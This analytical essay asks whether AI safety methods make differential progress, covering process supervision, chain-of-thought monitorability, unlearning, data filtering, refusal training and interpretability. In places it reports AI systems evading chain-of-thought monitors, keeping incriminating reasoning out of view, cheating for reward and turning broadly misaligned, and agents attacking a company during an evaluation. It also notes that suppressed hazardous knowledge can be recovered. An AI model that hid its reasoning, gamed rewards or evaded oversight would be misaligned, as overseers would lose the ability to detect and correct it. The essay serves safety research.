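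The experiment didn't test the training described in the safety argument. The announcement says OpenAI trained a model by rewarding each correct step, but the GPT-4 model that solved the problems never received those rewards. The reward model only chose among solutions the GPT-4 model had already written. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning for later, so they couldn't find out whether step rewards make a model's reasoning sounder or easier to read.

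Uesato and colleagues' study is better evidence for safety, although its capability result was less impressive. Process supervision in that study gave about the same accuracy as outcome supervision, and Lightman and colleagues report that it also reduced how often models reached correct answers through wrong reasoning. Equal capability with sounder reasoning is the result hoped for in the 2022 proposal. This is still a narrow kind of safety, since flawed reasoning in algebra isn't much like pursuing the wrong goals.

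### Steps that nobody endorsed

Human labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the Math-Shepherd method has a model continue several times from a given step and estimates the step's quality from the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step might score 0.75. Other researchers reduced the computation this takes by using more efficient searches.

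These automated methods still give feedback on every step, but a high score now means that the step tends to lead to correct answers, and no person has endorsed it. An unsound step, or one that nobody could follow, can score well if the model usually reaches the right answer from it. Automation therefore kept the part of process supervision that improves performance but removed the human endorsement on which OpenAI had based its safety argument.

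Companies also did not adopt process supervision as widely as OpenAI had hoped. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only the outcome, and that process reward models' scores are often noisy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a process reward model is itself learned, so it is opaque and a model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. A program that checks the answer avoids much of that problem and takes almost no compute to run.

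Some of the later research has a clear safety purpose. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trains process reward models on the easier levels of MATH and uses them to judge solutions to the harder ones. This imitates a future in which people can check only the easier part of what AI systems do. LeanPRM takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and trains a verifier to judge proofs in ordinary language. That could make mathematical reasoning much more trustworthy, but little of what people want from a safe system can be stated as a theorem.

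### The argument for methods that pay

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay from the company AE Studio, turns OpenAI's hope for process supervision into a general strategy. The essay assumes that safety researchers can't stop the powerful commercial incentives pushing companies towards more capable AI. Because those incentives will spread a technique that makes a system both safer and more capable, the essay prefers such a technique to one that improves only safety. In the best case it imagines, a technique would eliminate existential risk and be so useful that nobody could compete without it.

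This nearly reverses the rule against externalities, because AE Studio thinks capability gains are what get a project's results into use. AE Studio still warns against going ahead with capability work before robust techniques of this kind exist, and it calls safetywashing a real concern. The essay's main example is RLHF, and it also relies on o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

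The essay calls o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step of a chain of thought, rather than only the outcome, improves both capability and alignment, and cites a fourfold gain on a difficult jailbreak-resistance test. OpenAI's publications don't support this account of the training. Its o1 announcement describes large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but doesn't specify whether the rewards were for steps or answers. OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies because it wanted an unaltered record to read. It credited the safety gains to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them before answering. So o1 may well have had a negative alignment tax, but it isn't known to be an example of process supervision.

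AE Studio also had evidence from a survey of about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers, described in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. About 70% disagreed that people should not do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work.

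AE Studio recruited almost all of them through forum posts, with a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response, so the sample may not represent the field. The wording is a bigger problem, because almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and someone who accepts the 2022 criterion could reject a ban that broad. The answers show that most respondents opposed an absolute rule, but they don't show that respondents wanted to look for techniques that raise capability. More than 60% of them also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio's explanation is that they think capability research is moving so fast that alignment work adds little to it, which is close to Christiano's view of side effects.

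### One method with two uses

Commenters on the essay questioned whether a technique can have a negative alignment tax at all. One imagined an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Its developers could have it consider whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking whether actions will work makes the agent more capable. Adding an ethical check slows each decision slightly, so that check has a small positive tax. The design is useful for both purposes, but it would be misleading to subtract the ethical check's tax from the capability gained through the other check.

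The essay's defenders replied that some techniques can serve either purpose, while others by their nature improve safety and capability together. They gave RLHF as the best example of the second kind. But Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, which suggests that RLHF can serve either purpose too. So can process supervision. Lightman and colleagues asked their contractors whether each step was correct and useful for solving a problem. With the same software, they could have run a safety project by asking whether each step showed an intention to mislead the user.

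Another commenter pointed out that a company choosing how to spend its money compares a safety method with the best alternative, so the method still has a cost if the company knows a cheaper way to get the same capability. This explains what happened to human step labels better than OpenAI's own analysis did. Process supervision beat outcome supervision on the same small models, so it seemed to have a negative tax. But a company could also spend the money on far more automatically checked answers, and many apparently decided that was a better use of it.

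The most serious objection concerns the kind of tax that matters for existential risk. Alignment work might on average make AI more useful, while the first safe powerful system remains harder to build than the first dangerous one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system takes 100 units of research and a safe one takes 130. An alignment technique then makes all research easier, cutting both figures by a tenth:

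| | Dangerous system | Safe system | Extra work for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| After it helps all research | 90 | 117 | 27 |
| After it helps only the safe route | 100 | 95 | −5 |

In the middle row, the technique's gains more than make up for the resources it used, but the dangerous system still arrives before the safe one, and sooner than it otherwise would have. AE Studio accepted the distinction and said it was hoping for techniques strong enough to move developers onto the safe route, as in the last row. That would be a very large amount of differential progress. Neither RLHF nor process supervision has been shown to do anything like this, and better maths scores are no reason to expect it.

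### Critics that help people check

A process reward model gives each step of a model's reasoning a numerical score. A critic model explains in words what is wrong with an answer. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) treats both as kinds of process supervision.

Critic models appeal to safety researchers because it's often easier to judge an objection than to come up with it. Someone reviewing a thousand lines of code may miss a bug but recognise it when a critic points to the line. OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT and reported in 2024 that people who used it to review ChatGPT's code did better than unaided reviewers about 60% of the time. If this kind of help lets people supervise harder work, they may be able to keep checking systems that know more than they do.

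The same critic can improve the product with no person involved. A developer can have a model write an answer and then revise it in response to the critic's objections. The developer can also use those objections to produce cleaner training data, which makes the next model a better programmer.

Whether work on a critic counts as safety research depends on how many more errors people catch with the critic's help and how much the critic raises the model's own scores. The critic's accuracy alone isn't enough to judge this, because it mostly tracks capability, as does a model's own score on a benchmark intended for oversight.

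The default trend is especially uncertain here. The 2025 paper cites research in which general language models could criticise solutions step by step when prompted, while specialised process reward models typically failed on problems harder than the standard sets. This suggests that general progress makes models much better at criticising reasoning, even without special work on it. But a more capable model may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. A critic improves safety relative to the trend only if it helps reviewers more than these mistakes hinder them.

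### From rewarding reasoning to reading it

From 2024, AI companies trained models to write much longer chains of thought before answering, because this let the models solve harder problems. It also had a safety benefit that took no extra work, because people or other models could read the reasoning and look for signs that a model meant to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a fragile opportunity for AI safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

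Researchers who want to monitor a model's reasoning have a reason to be careful with process supervision. If trainers reward steps that look acceptable, a model may learn to write such steps whether or not they reflect how it reaches its decisions, which would make its reasoning less useful as evidence. The 2023 argument was for rewarding human-endorsed reasoning, whereas a company that wants to monitor reasoning has grounds for leaving it alone, as OpenAI said it had done with o1's policy compliance. Human labels for the correctness of algebra probably do little damage of this kind, but labels for good intentions might do a great deal.

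*Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure it, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models at the time scored highly on both.

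OpenAI instead tested whether a monitor could tell good behaviour from bad. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the score is

true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and correctly clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the good cases. This avoids a flaw in R-Judge, where answering "unsafe" every time scored fairly well. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents this metric, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

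OpenAI was still optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to change how they wrote their reasoning. The paper presented this as reassuring because a model that can't easily shape its written reasoning is more likely to leave an informative record.

### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. The system card called the decrease in monitorability substantial. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes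 the card's finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so the decrease probably isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

Part of the explanation may be that more capable models need to write down less, and part may be a change in design that Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains. A language model normally passes information through its layers once for each piece of text it produces. Astra sends information from later layers back to earlier ones, so it uses some layers more than once before writing anything. A model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers and need less memory. With this design, more of the model's reasoning also happens where nobody can read it. In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

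Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, replied to critics that the depth of the model's computation, roughly the number of layers information passes through before the model writes each piece of text, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics were more worried about where the technique would lead, and Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. This is AE Studio's argument in reverse, since commercial pressure spreads whatever improves performance, including designs that make a safety method stop working.

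The criterion can also be hard to apply to a whole model, as it is with Astra. OpenAI found Astra more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra therefore improved on some safety measures but got worse on monitorability, and the verdict depends on how much weight each measure gets. The measures may also be linked, because if the flagging system relies on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could come from Astra writing down less that looks suspicious.

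### A benefit that fades

The formula used so far compares safety before and after a project at the level of capability the model has when someone runs the test. That can give too much credit to a benefit that shrinks as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the chain of thought lets monitors catch 30 more of every 100 harmful actions than watching actions alone, and that this advantage shrinks by 2 for each further point of capability. After C more points, the advantage is

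30 − 2C

Compare it with a less impressive method that catches 10 more and keeps doing so:

| Further capability gained | Advantage from reading reasoning | Advantage from the steadier method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 |

In a test on today's model, reading the reasoning scores three times as high as the steadier method. Someone who expects the worst dangers to come from much more capable models should still prefer the steadier method, because reading the reasoning will have stopped helping by then. Researchers could show this difference by testing each safety method on models of several sizes and reporting how its benefit changes.

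A temporary benefit can still be valuable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and much of what people know about the incident comes from the agents' chains of thought. Whatever researchers learned from those records will still be useful if later models leave poorer ones. A method that works for two years may also give researchers time to develop a replacement, provided that somebody is doing so. The danger is that a company relies on the method in its safety case and doesn't notice that it has weakened. OpenAI rightly concluded from its Astra tests that it needs ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

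The decline also changes the default trend. When companies first trained models to reason at length, greater capability came with more reasoning for people to read, so k was positive. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI says it now expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a written chain, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make the chain easier for a model to control. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, as the company says, and a model that can control its reasoning isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But if the forecast is right, k is now negative, and an estimate based on 2024 models would have the wrong sign. A project that only kept monitorability from falling would then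 count as differential progress.

Such projects may no longer recover their costs. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power, so a company that chooses it accepts a positive alignment tax. Readable reasoning began as a by-product of making models more capable, but AE Studio's mechanism would now lead companies to give it up.

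The remaining options are agreements and rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Pachocki to lead efforts towards an industry standard on monitorability. Winter (2026) holds in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, including Korbak and Balesni, went further in an open letter, saying that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. The three believe their work on the issue led to their dismissal, but OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

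Their proposal would apply a version of the differential test to capabilities research, whereas the 2022 proposal applied it only to work called safety research. A new architecture can affect safety as much as several safety projects, for better or worse, but nobody fills in an X-Risk Sheet for it.

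## Removing dangerous knowledge and training refusals

Some safety techniques aim to change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone. A developer might remove what a model knows about making pathogens, or train it to refuse requests for help with crimes. The differential test should be easiest to apply to these techniques, because if the model's general ability doesn't change, the whole safety gain counts as differential progress.

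### Unlearning

Most developers guard against misuse by training models to refuse, but people keep finding prompts that get round refusals. *Unlearning* removes the knowledge itself, so that someone who gets past the refusals finds little of use. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test for unlearning, because most developers kept their own tests private. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous facts or is closely related to them, because a test of the dangerous facts themselves would help attackers.

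The team also withheld 122 biology questions it considered too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the withheld ones.

Li and colleagues' own unlearning method, RMU, works on a model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and minimises

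average of |a − c·u|² on hazardous text + α × average of |a − a₀|² on ordinary text

Here, a is an activation in the model under training, a₀ is the same activation in the frozen copy, u is a random direction chosen once, and c and α are settings. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers can't use. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, near their original values. Adjusting three layers was enough.

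| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the biology questions in WMDP from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing would give 25%). Zephyr's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by one point. RMU counts as safety research on all four readings of the 2022 criterion.

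### When damage looks like safety

An unlearning method can also lower a model's WMDP score by making the model worse at everything, since this kind of knowledge rises almost in step with general capability. Li and colleagues' results for three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr show this problem.

The formula for differential progress can be applied here with 100 minus the WMDP biology score as safety and the MMLU score as capability. Between the original Zephyr and the original Yi, the biology score rises by 0.8 points for each point of MMLU, so k is about −0.8. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but the differences between the methods are large.

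| Method applied to Zephyr | MMLU change | Safety gain | Gain expected from the MMLU change | Differential progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | −1.0 | 32.5 | 0.8 | +31.7 |
| SCRUB | −6.9 | 19.9 | 5.5 | +14.4 |
| SSD | −17.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | −0.4 |
| LLMU | −13.4 | 4.2 | 10.7 | −6.5 |
| Replace the model with random guessing | −33.1 | 38.7 | 26.5 | +12.2 |

Random guessing scores best if we look only at the safety gain. The subtraction correctly discounts SSD and LLMU, which improved Zephyr's safety score mostly by making it less capable. But it still gives random guessing 12 points, because the straight line fits poorly so far below the models it was fitted to. SCRUB earns only slightly more than random guessing, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. SCRUB would have looked like a success with a moderate loss of capability if we had used only MMLU.

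The rule against capabilities externalities does not help here, because it forbids only gains in capability and every row of the table satisfies it. So anyone reporting a lower WMDP score also has to report the loss of general ability, preferably measured on more than one kind of test.

RMU lowered Zephyr's average MMLU score only slightly, but the loss was uneven. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, while its scores in virology and computer security dropped a lot. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a fall of 30 points in two of them lowers the average by about one point, which is as much as Zephyr lost overall. Li and colleagues attributed the uneven loss to the Wikipedia text, which did not indicate which virology RMU should preserve. They had collected biology papers for that purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was unlike the hazardous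 text, because otherwise the model relearned the hazardous knowledge.

Medical students and security staff lose the most from this. Li and colleagues suggest that companies give approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

### When the knowledge comes back

People can sometimes recover knowledge that a developer has suppressed in a model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

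*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Someone who knew no biology could therefore use this rule to beat the unlearned Zephyr, which scored 31.2%. A score that low could mean that RMU stops the model from making sense of the questions but leaves some of the knowledge in place. This isn't proof, because Zephyr may never have relied on answer length.

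How much recovery matters depends on who has the model's parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply unlearning last, after any extra training that a customer has paid for, so most users can't undo it. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public. For such a model, the 32.5-point gain applies at release, and a fair estimate would use the WMDP score after a serious attempt at recovery. The loss of virology knowledge remains for ordinary users, because they won't retrain the model to recover it.

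### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning the dangerous knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their training text. They had another language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then removed any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, a milder version of the filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. This cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

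The team needed a better safety measure than the standard WMDP score because their unfiltered model reached only about 50%, hardly more than it could get by always picking the longest answer. They made two stricter tests. The first dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and the second scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. Filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's activations much as RMU does, lowered the score further. This is presumably because a model that never learned the biology can still exploit quirks in the options, while a model with disrupted activations can't.

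To measure general ability, the team used MMLU without its biology subjects, along with tests of common sense and reading comprehension, and saw no loss from filtering. They tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap heavily with WMDP. That's reasonable, but it excludes the subjects where a loss was most likely, so "no loss of unrelated ability" partly depends on what counts as unrelated.

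The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining on hazardous text as models protected after training. Retraining on harmless text soon undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. However, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies, and no defence in the study withstood every attack.

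There are signs that filtering pretraining data helps more as models get larger, unlike reading a model's chain of thought. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, which found that filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in the larger models. If that pattern continued, tests on small models would understate the differential progress from filtering. But the largest model in that study is tiny by current standards.

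The same source shows how easily developers can end up without a baseline. Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and nobody knows how well it would have done with them included. O'Brien and colleagues can tell how much performance they lost by filtering because they also trained a matching model on unfiltered data, but training a leading model twice just to measure the difference would be very expensive for a company.

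Filtering doesn't seem to work for behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic or harmful text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge.

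### What refusals cost a reasoning model

Developers mostly deal with harmful tendencies by training models to refuse. This can lower performance in chatbots, as it did with RLHF, and the loss can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models that other groups had fine-tuned from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two datasets. DirectRefusal puts a short fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought.

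The *harmful score* is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer. For the reasoning model s1.1, the results were:

| Stage | Average on three reasoning tests (%) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

SafeChain's creators had reported that their data could even improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three.

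Reasoning training raised capability with no work on safety, and the harmful score rose too, so these experiments provide their own default trend. The table below uses a separate trend line for each model, from the original Qwen to the reasoning model. Capability is the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and safety is 100 minus the harmful score.

| Reasoning model | Refusal data | GPQA change | Safety gain | Gain expected from the GPQA change | Differential progress |
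|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | −23.2 | 59.6 | 55.8 | +3.8 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | −7.1 | 29.6 | 17.0 | +12.6 |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | −15.2 | 44.4 | 34.0 | +10.4 |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | −1.0 | 8.6 | 2.3 | +6.3 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | −14.6 | 28.3 | 20.6 | +7.7 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | −8.1 | −1.0 | 11.4 | −12.4 |

DirectRefusal made s1.1 almost 60 points safer, but the trend predicts 56 of those points from the model's loss of ability alone. The DeepSeek model ended with a GPQA score of 40.4%, the same as the original Qwen's. Its developer could have skipped both kinds of training and kept the original Qwen, which gives harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions, compared with 6.3% for the trained model. SafeChain made LIMO worse at reasoning and very slightly more harmful.

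A line through two models is a rough guide, and the original Qwen had probably already had some safety training. The harmful score also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions, so DirectRefusal could make a model less useful than its reasoning scores suggest.

DirectRefusal may have taught the models to stop thinking, since every example shows the same brief thought, but length can't be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance. Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, that examples resembling a model's own reasoning do less damage. That would fit the DeepSeek model's loss of only one point with SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a close relative of that model.

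Researchers have since tried several remedies, such as writing new examples that lead a model to reason about safety and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards results that can be verified. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from its level just before safety training. By that definition, DirectRefusal lowered s1.1's reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added.

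The trade-off also appears in ordinary refusal training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that mixing general examples into the safety data didn't remove it with any of the general datasets tested. The dataset that best protected general ability also gave a smaller safety gain. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trains on selected human preference examples, and claims to align the model as well as the full set does while keeping its general abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and adds that even the better remedies leave a slight loss.

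### Updates that leave ordinary tasks alone

"Inevitably" may be too strong. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids most of the loss by restricting how safety training can change the model.

Much of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a layer's inputs by a table of weights, W. Collect the inputs K that reach a layer while the model does general tasks, so that the layer's outputs on those tasks are WK. Safety training changes the weights by some amount Δ, and the new outputs are

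(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

If ΔK = 0, the outputs on general tasks don't change. Changes with this property lie in the *null space* of K. Niu and colleagues calculate each safety update in the usual way and then project it into the null space, which discards the part that would affect general tasks.

For example, suppose a layer has only two weights, 3 and 2, and that general tasks always produce the input (1, 0) while harmful requests produce (1, 1). The layer outputs 3 for a general task and 3 + 2 = 5 for a harmful request, and safety training is meant to lower the 5.

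| | Weights | Output on general tasks | Output on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary update of (−1, −4) | (2, −2) | 2 | 0 |
| Projected update of (0, −4) | (3, −2) | 3 | 1 |

The projected update achieves most of the safety improvement and does not affect the general tasks. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never worsens the safety training objective, though the example shows that it can improve the objective less than an unrestricted step. Real models have few directions that general tasks never use, so the team also allows updates along directions that those tasks hardly use. To find these directions, the team runs 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the model.

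On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the method did about as well on one attack test as a rival called W-DOOR, at almost no cost:

| | HarmBench attacks that succeed (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K, school maths (%) | MATH, harder maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| Null-space method | 0.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 75.1 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 37.2 |

The largest loss on any of the seven general tests was 2.9 points, for a Llama model on a test of instruction following. This result meets the criterion in the 2022 proposal, a large gain in safety with capability almost unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applies null-space projection to unlearning and reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU.

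The trade-off remains, however. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability held up better but safety got worse. Each extra example rules out directions in which safety training could change the model. Protecting everything a model can do would leave almost no room for safety training.

### What flat scores can miss

The projection protects only the kinds of task in its sample, and the general tests cover mostly the same kinds, so they could miss a decline in translation, for example. The sample's maths questions come from the same work as GSM8K, so an unchanged GSM8K score isn't surprising. None of the team's fourteen benchmarks measures over-refusal, so a model that had started refusing harmless questions about medicines could have got the same scores.

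Sampling error can also mask small losses. A score of 75% on a 500-question test has a sampling error of about two points, so a real one-point loss may not show up. One of the reasoning tests in Huang and colleagues' study was a 30-question maths exam, on which a single answer is worth more than three points. DirectRefusal's losses are far too large to be noise, but supporting a claim of no loss requires much larger tests.

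More worryingly, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much training data may affect a model in ways "beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". Narrow training can have wide effects. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malevolent answers on unrelated subjects, while remaining coherent. A general test of knowledge or reasoning might not have detected the change.

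That experiment raises the reverse of the problem with refusals, because the developer wants a new ability without the bad behaviour that comes with it. *Selective Generalization* (2025) compared seven methods for doing this and found a consistent trade-off between learning the ability and keeping the model aligned. So even when the project starts from capability, the safety method tends to limit how well the model learns the ability, and it would be wrong to judge the method by its effect on behaviour alone.

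Later research found that models which learned to cheat for reward also became badly misaligned in general. Presenting the cheating as acceptable during training prevented this wider misalignment, though the models still learned to cheat. This is probably because acceptable cheating doesn't imply a bad character, so training doesn't push the model towards one. Telling the model in a prompt that cheating is acceptable can leave a hidden trigger that brings the bad behaviour back, so *Inoculation Adapters* puts the explanation in a small add-on to the model and removes the add-on before release.

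## Interpretability research and its use in building models

RMU and null-space projection change particular numbers inside a model, so their inventors needed some idea of what those numbers do. Interpretability researchers try to find that out. A language model contains billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and its makers can't look up why it gave a certain answer. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its parts, as an engineer might learn how a machine works by taking it apart.

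Several interpretability tools come up below. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates something from them, such as whether the model has just made a false claim. A *steering vector* is a direction in the activations that researchers add or subtract to change how the model behaves. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits activations into many separate features, which people or other models then label.

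Safety researchers want interpretability tools because a model with the wrong goals might behave well in every test. But a better understanding of how models work can also help people build more capable ones. The formula for differential progress misses both effects. A paper that explains how a model does something doesn't change the model, so the changes in safety (ΔS) and capabilities (ΔC) are both zero, however important the discovery. The paper's effects depend on how other people use it, and researchers filling in the X-Risk Sheet can only forecast them.

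### Hungry Hungry Hippos

In one case, a discovery can be traced into the design of a new architecture, H3, which *Hungry Hungry Hippos* introduced in December 2022 to handle longer texts than a transformer can. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses *attention* to compare each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so for a text of n pieces the computation grows with n². H3 instead uses *state space models*, which keep a running summary of the text, and its computation grows with n log n. Ignoring constant factors, a text of 100,000 pieces needs 10 billion units of computation with attention and about 1.7 million with H3.

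Earlier state space models were bad at looking things up in text they had already read. The H3 team studied this with a task called *associative recall*, in which a model sees pairs such as a–2, c–4 and b–3, then sees "a" again and should answer 2. To show how attention does this, the team sketched a small two-layer model, which it said was inspired by Anthropic's research on *induction heads*, the parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. One layer labels each item with the item before it. A later layer looks for an item whose label matches the current item and copies it, so after the second "a" it copies the 2, which is labeled "a".

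Interpretability research gave H3's designers an explanation of something that attention could do and its rivals couldn't. The state space model itself came from older work on a method called HiPPO. The paper introducing Hyena, a later architecture that builds on H3, also thanks interpretability researchers for inspiration.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer, because neither seemed likely to become the leading design. A commenter added that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had reached the best models. He thought Sutton's Bitter Lesson applied to almost all attempts to build extra structure into a network. Exceptions raised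 in the discussion included attention and the connections that let information skip layers.

State space models have done better than the post predicted, since several companies have released language models that combine them with attention. But the interpretability work deserves only a small part of the credit. The H3 team could have found the weakness just by testing state space models on recall, and nobody has estimated how much later H3 would have arrived without the sketch. The commenter also warned that a single case gives little information, because so few advances last and one that did could have a very large effect.

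Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, claims much more for the field, crediting the study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models. He was defending interpretability against researchers who dismiss it, so he had a reason to emphasise its practical successes. The claim is still a problem for anyone who defends interpretability as safety research on the grounds that it has had little effect on capability.

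### Using the tools in training

H3's designers borrowed an idea. More recently, developers have begun to put the tools themselves into training.

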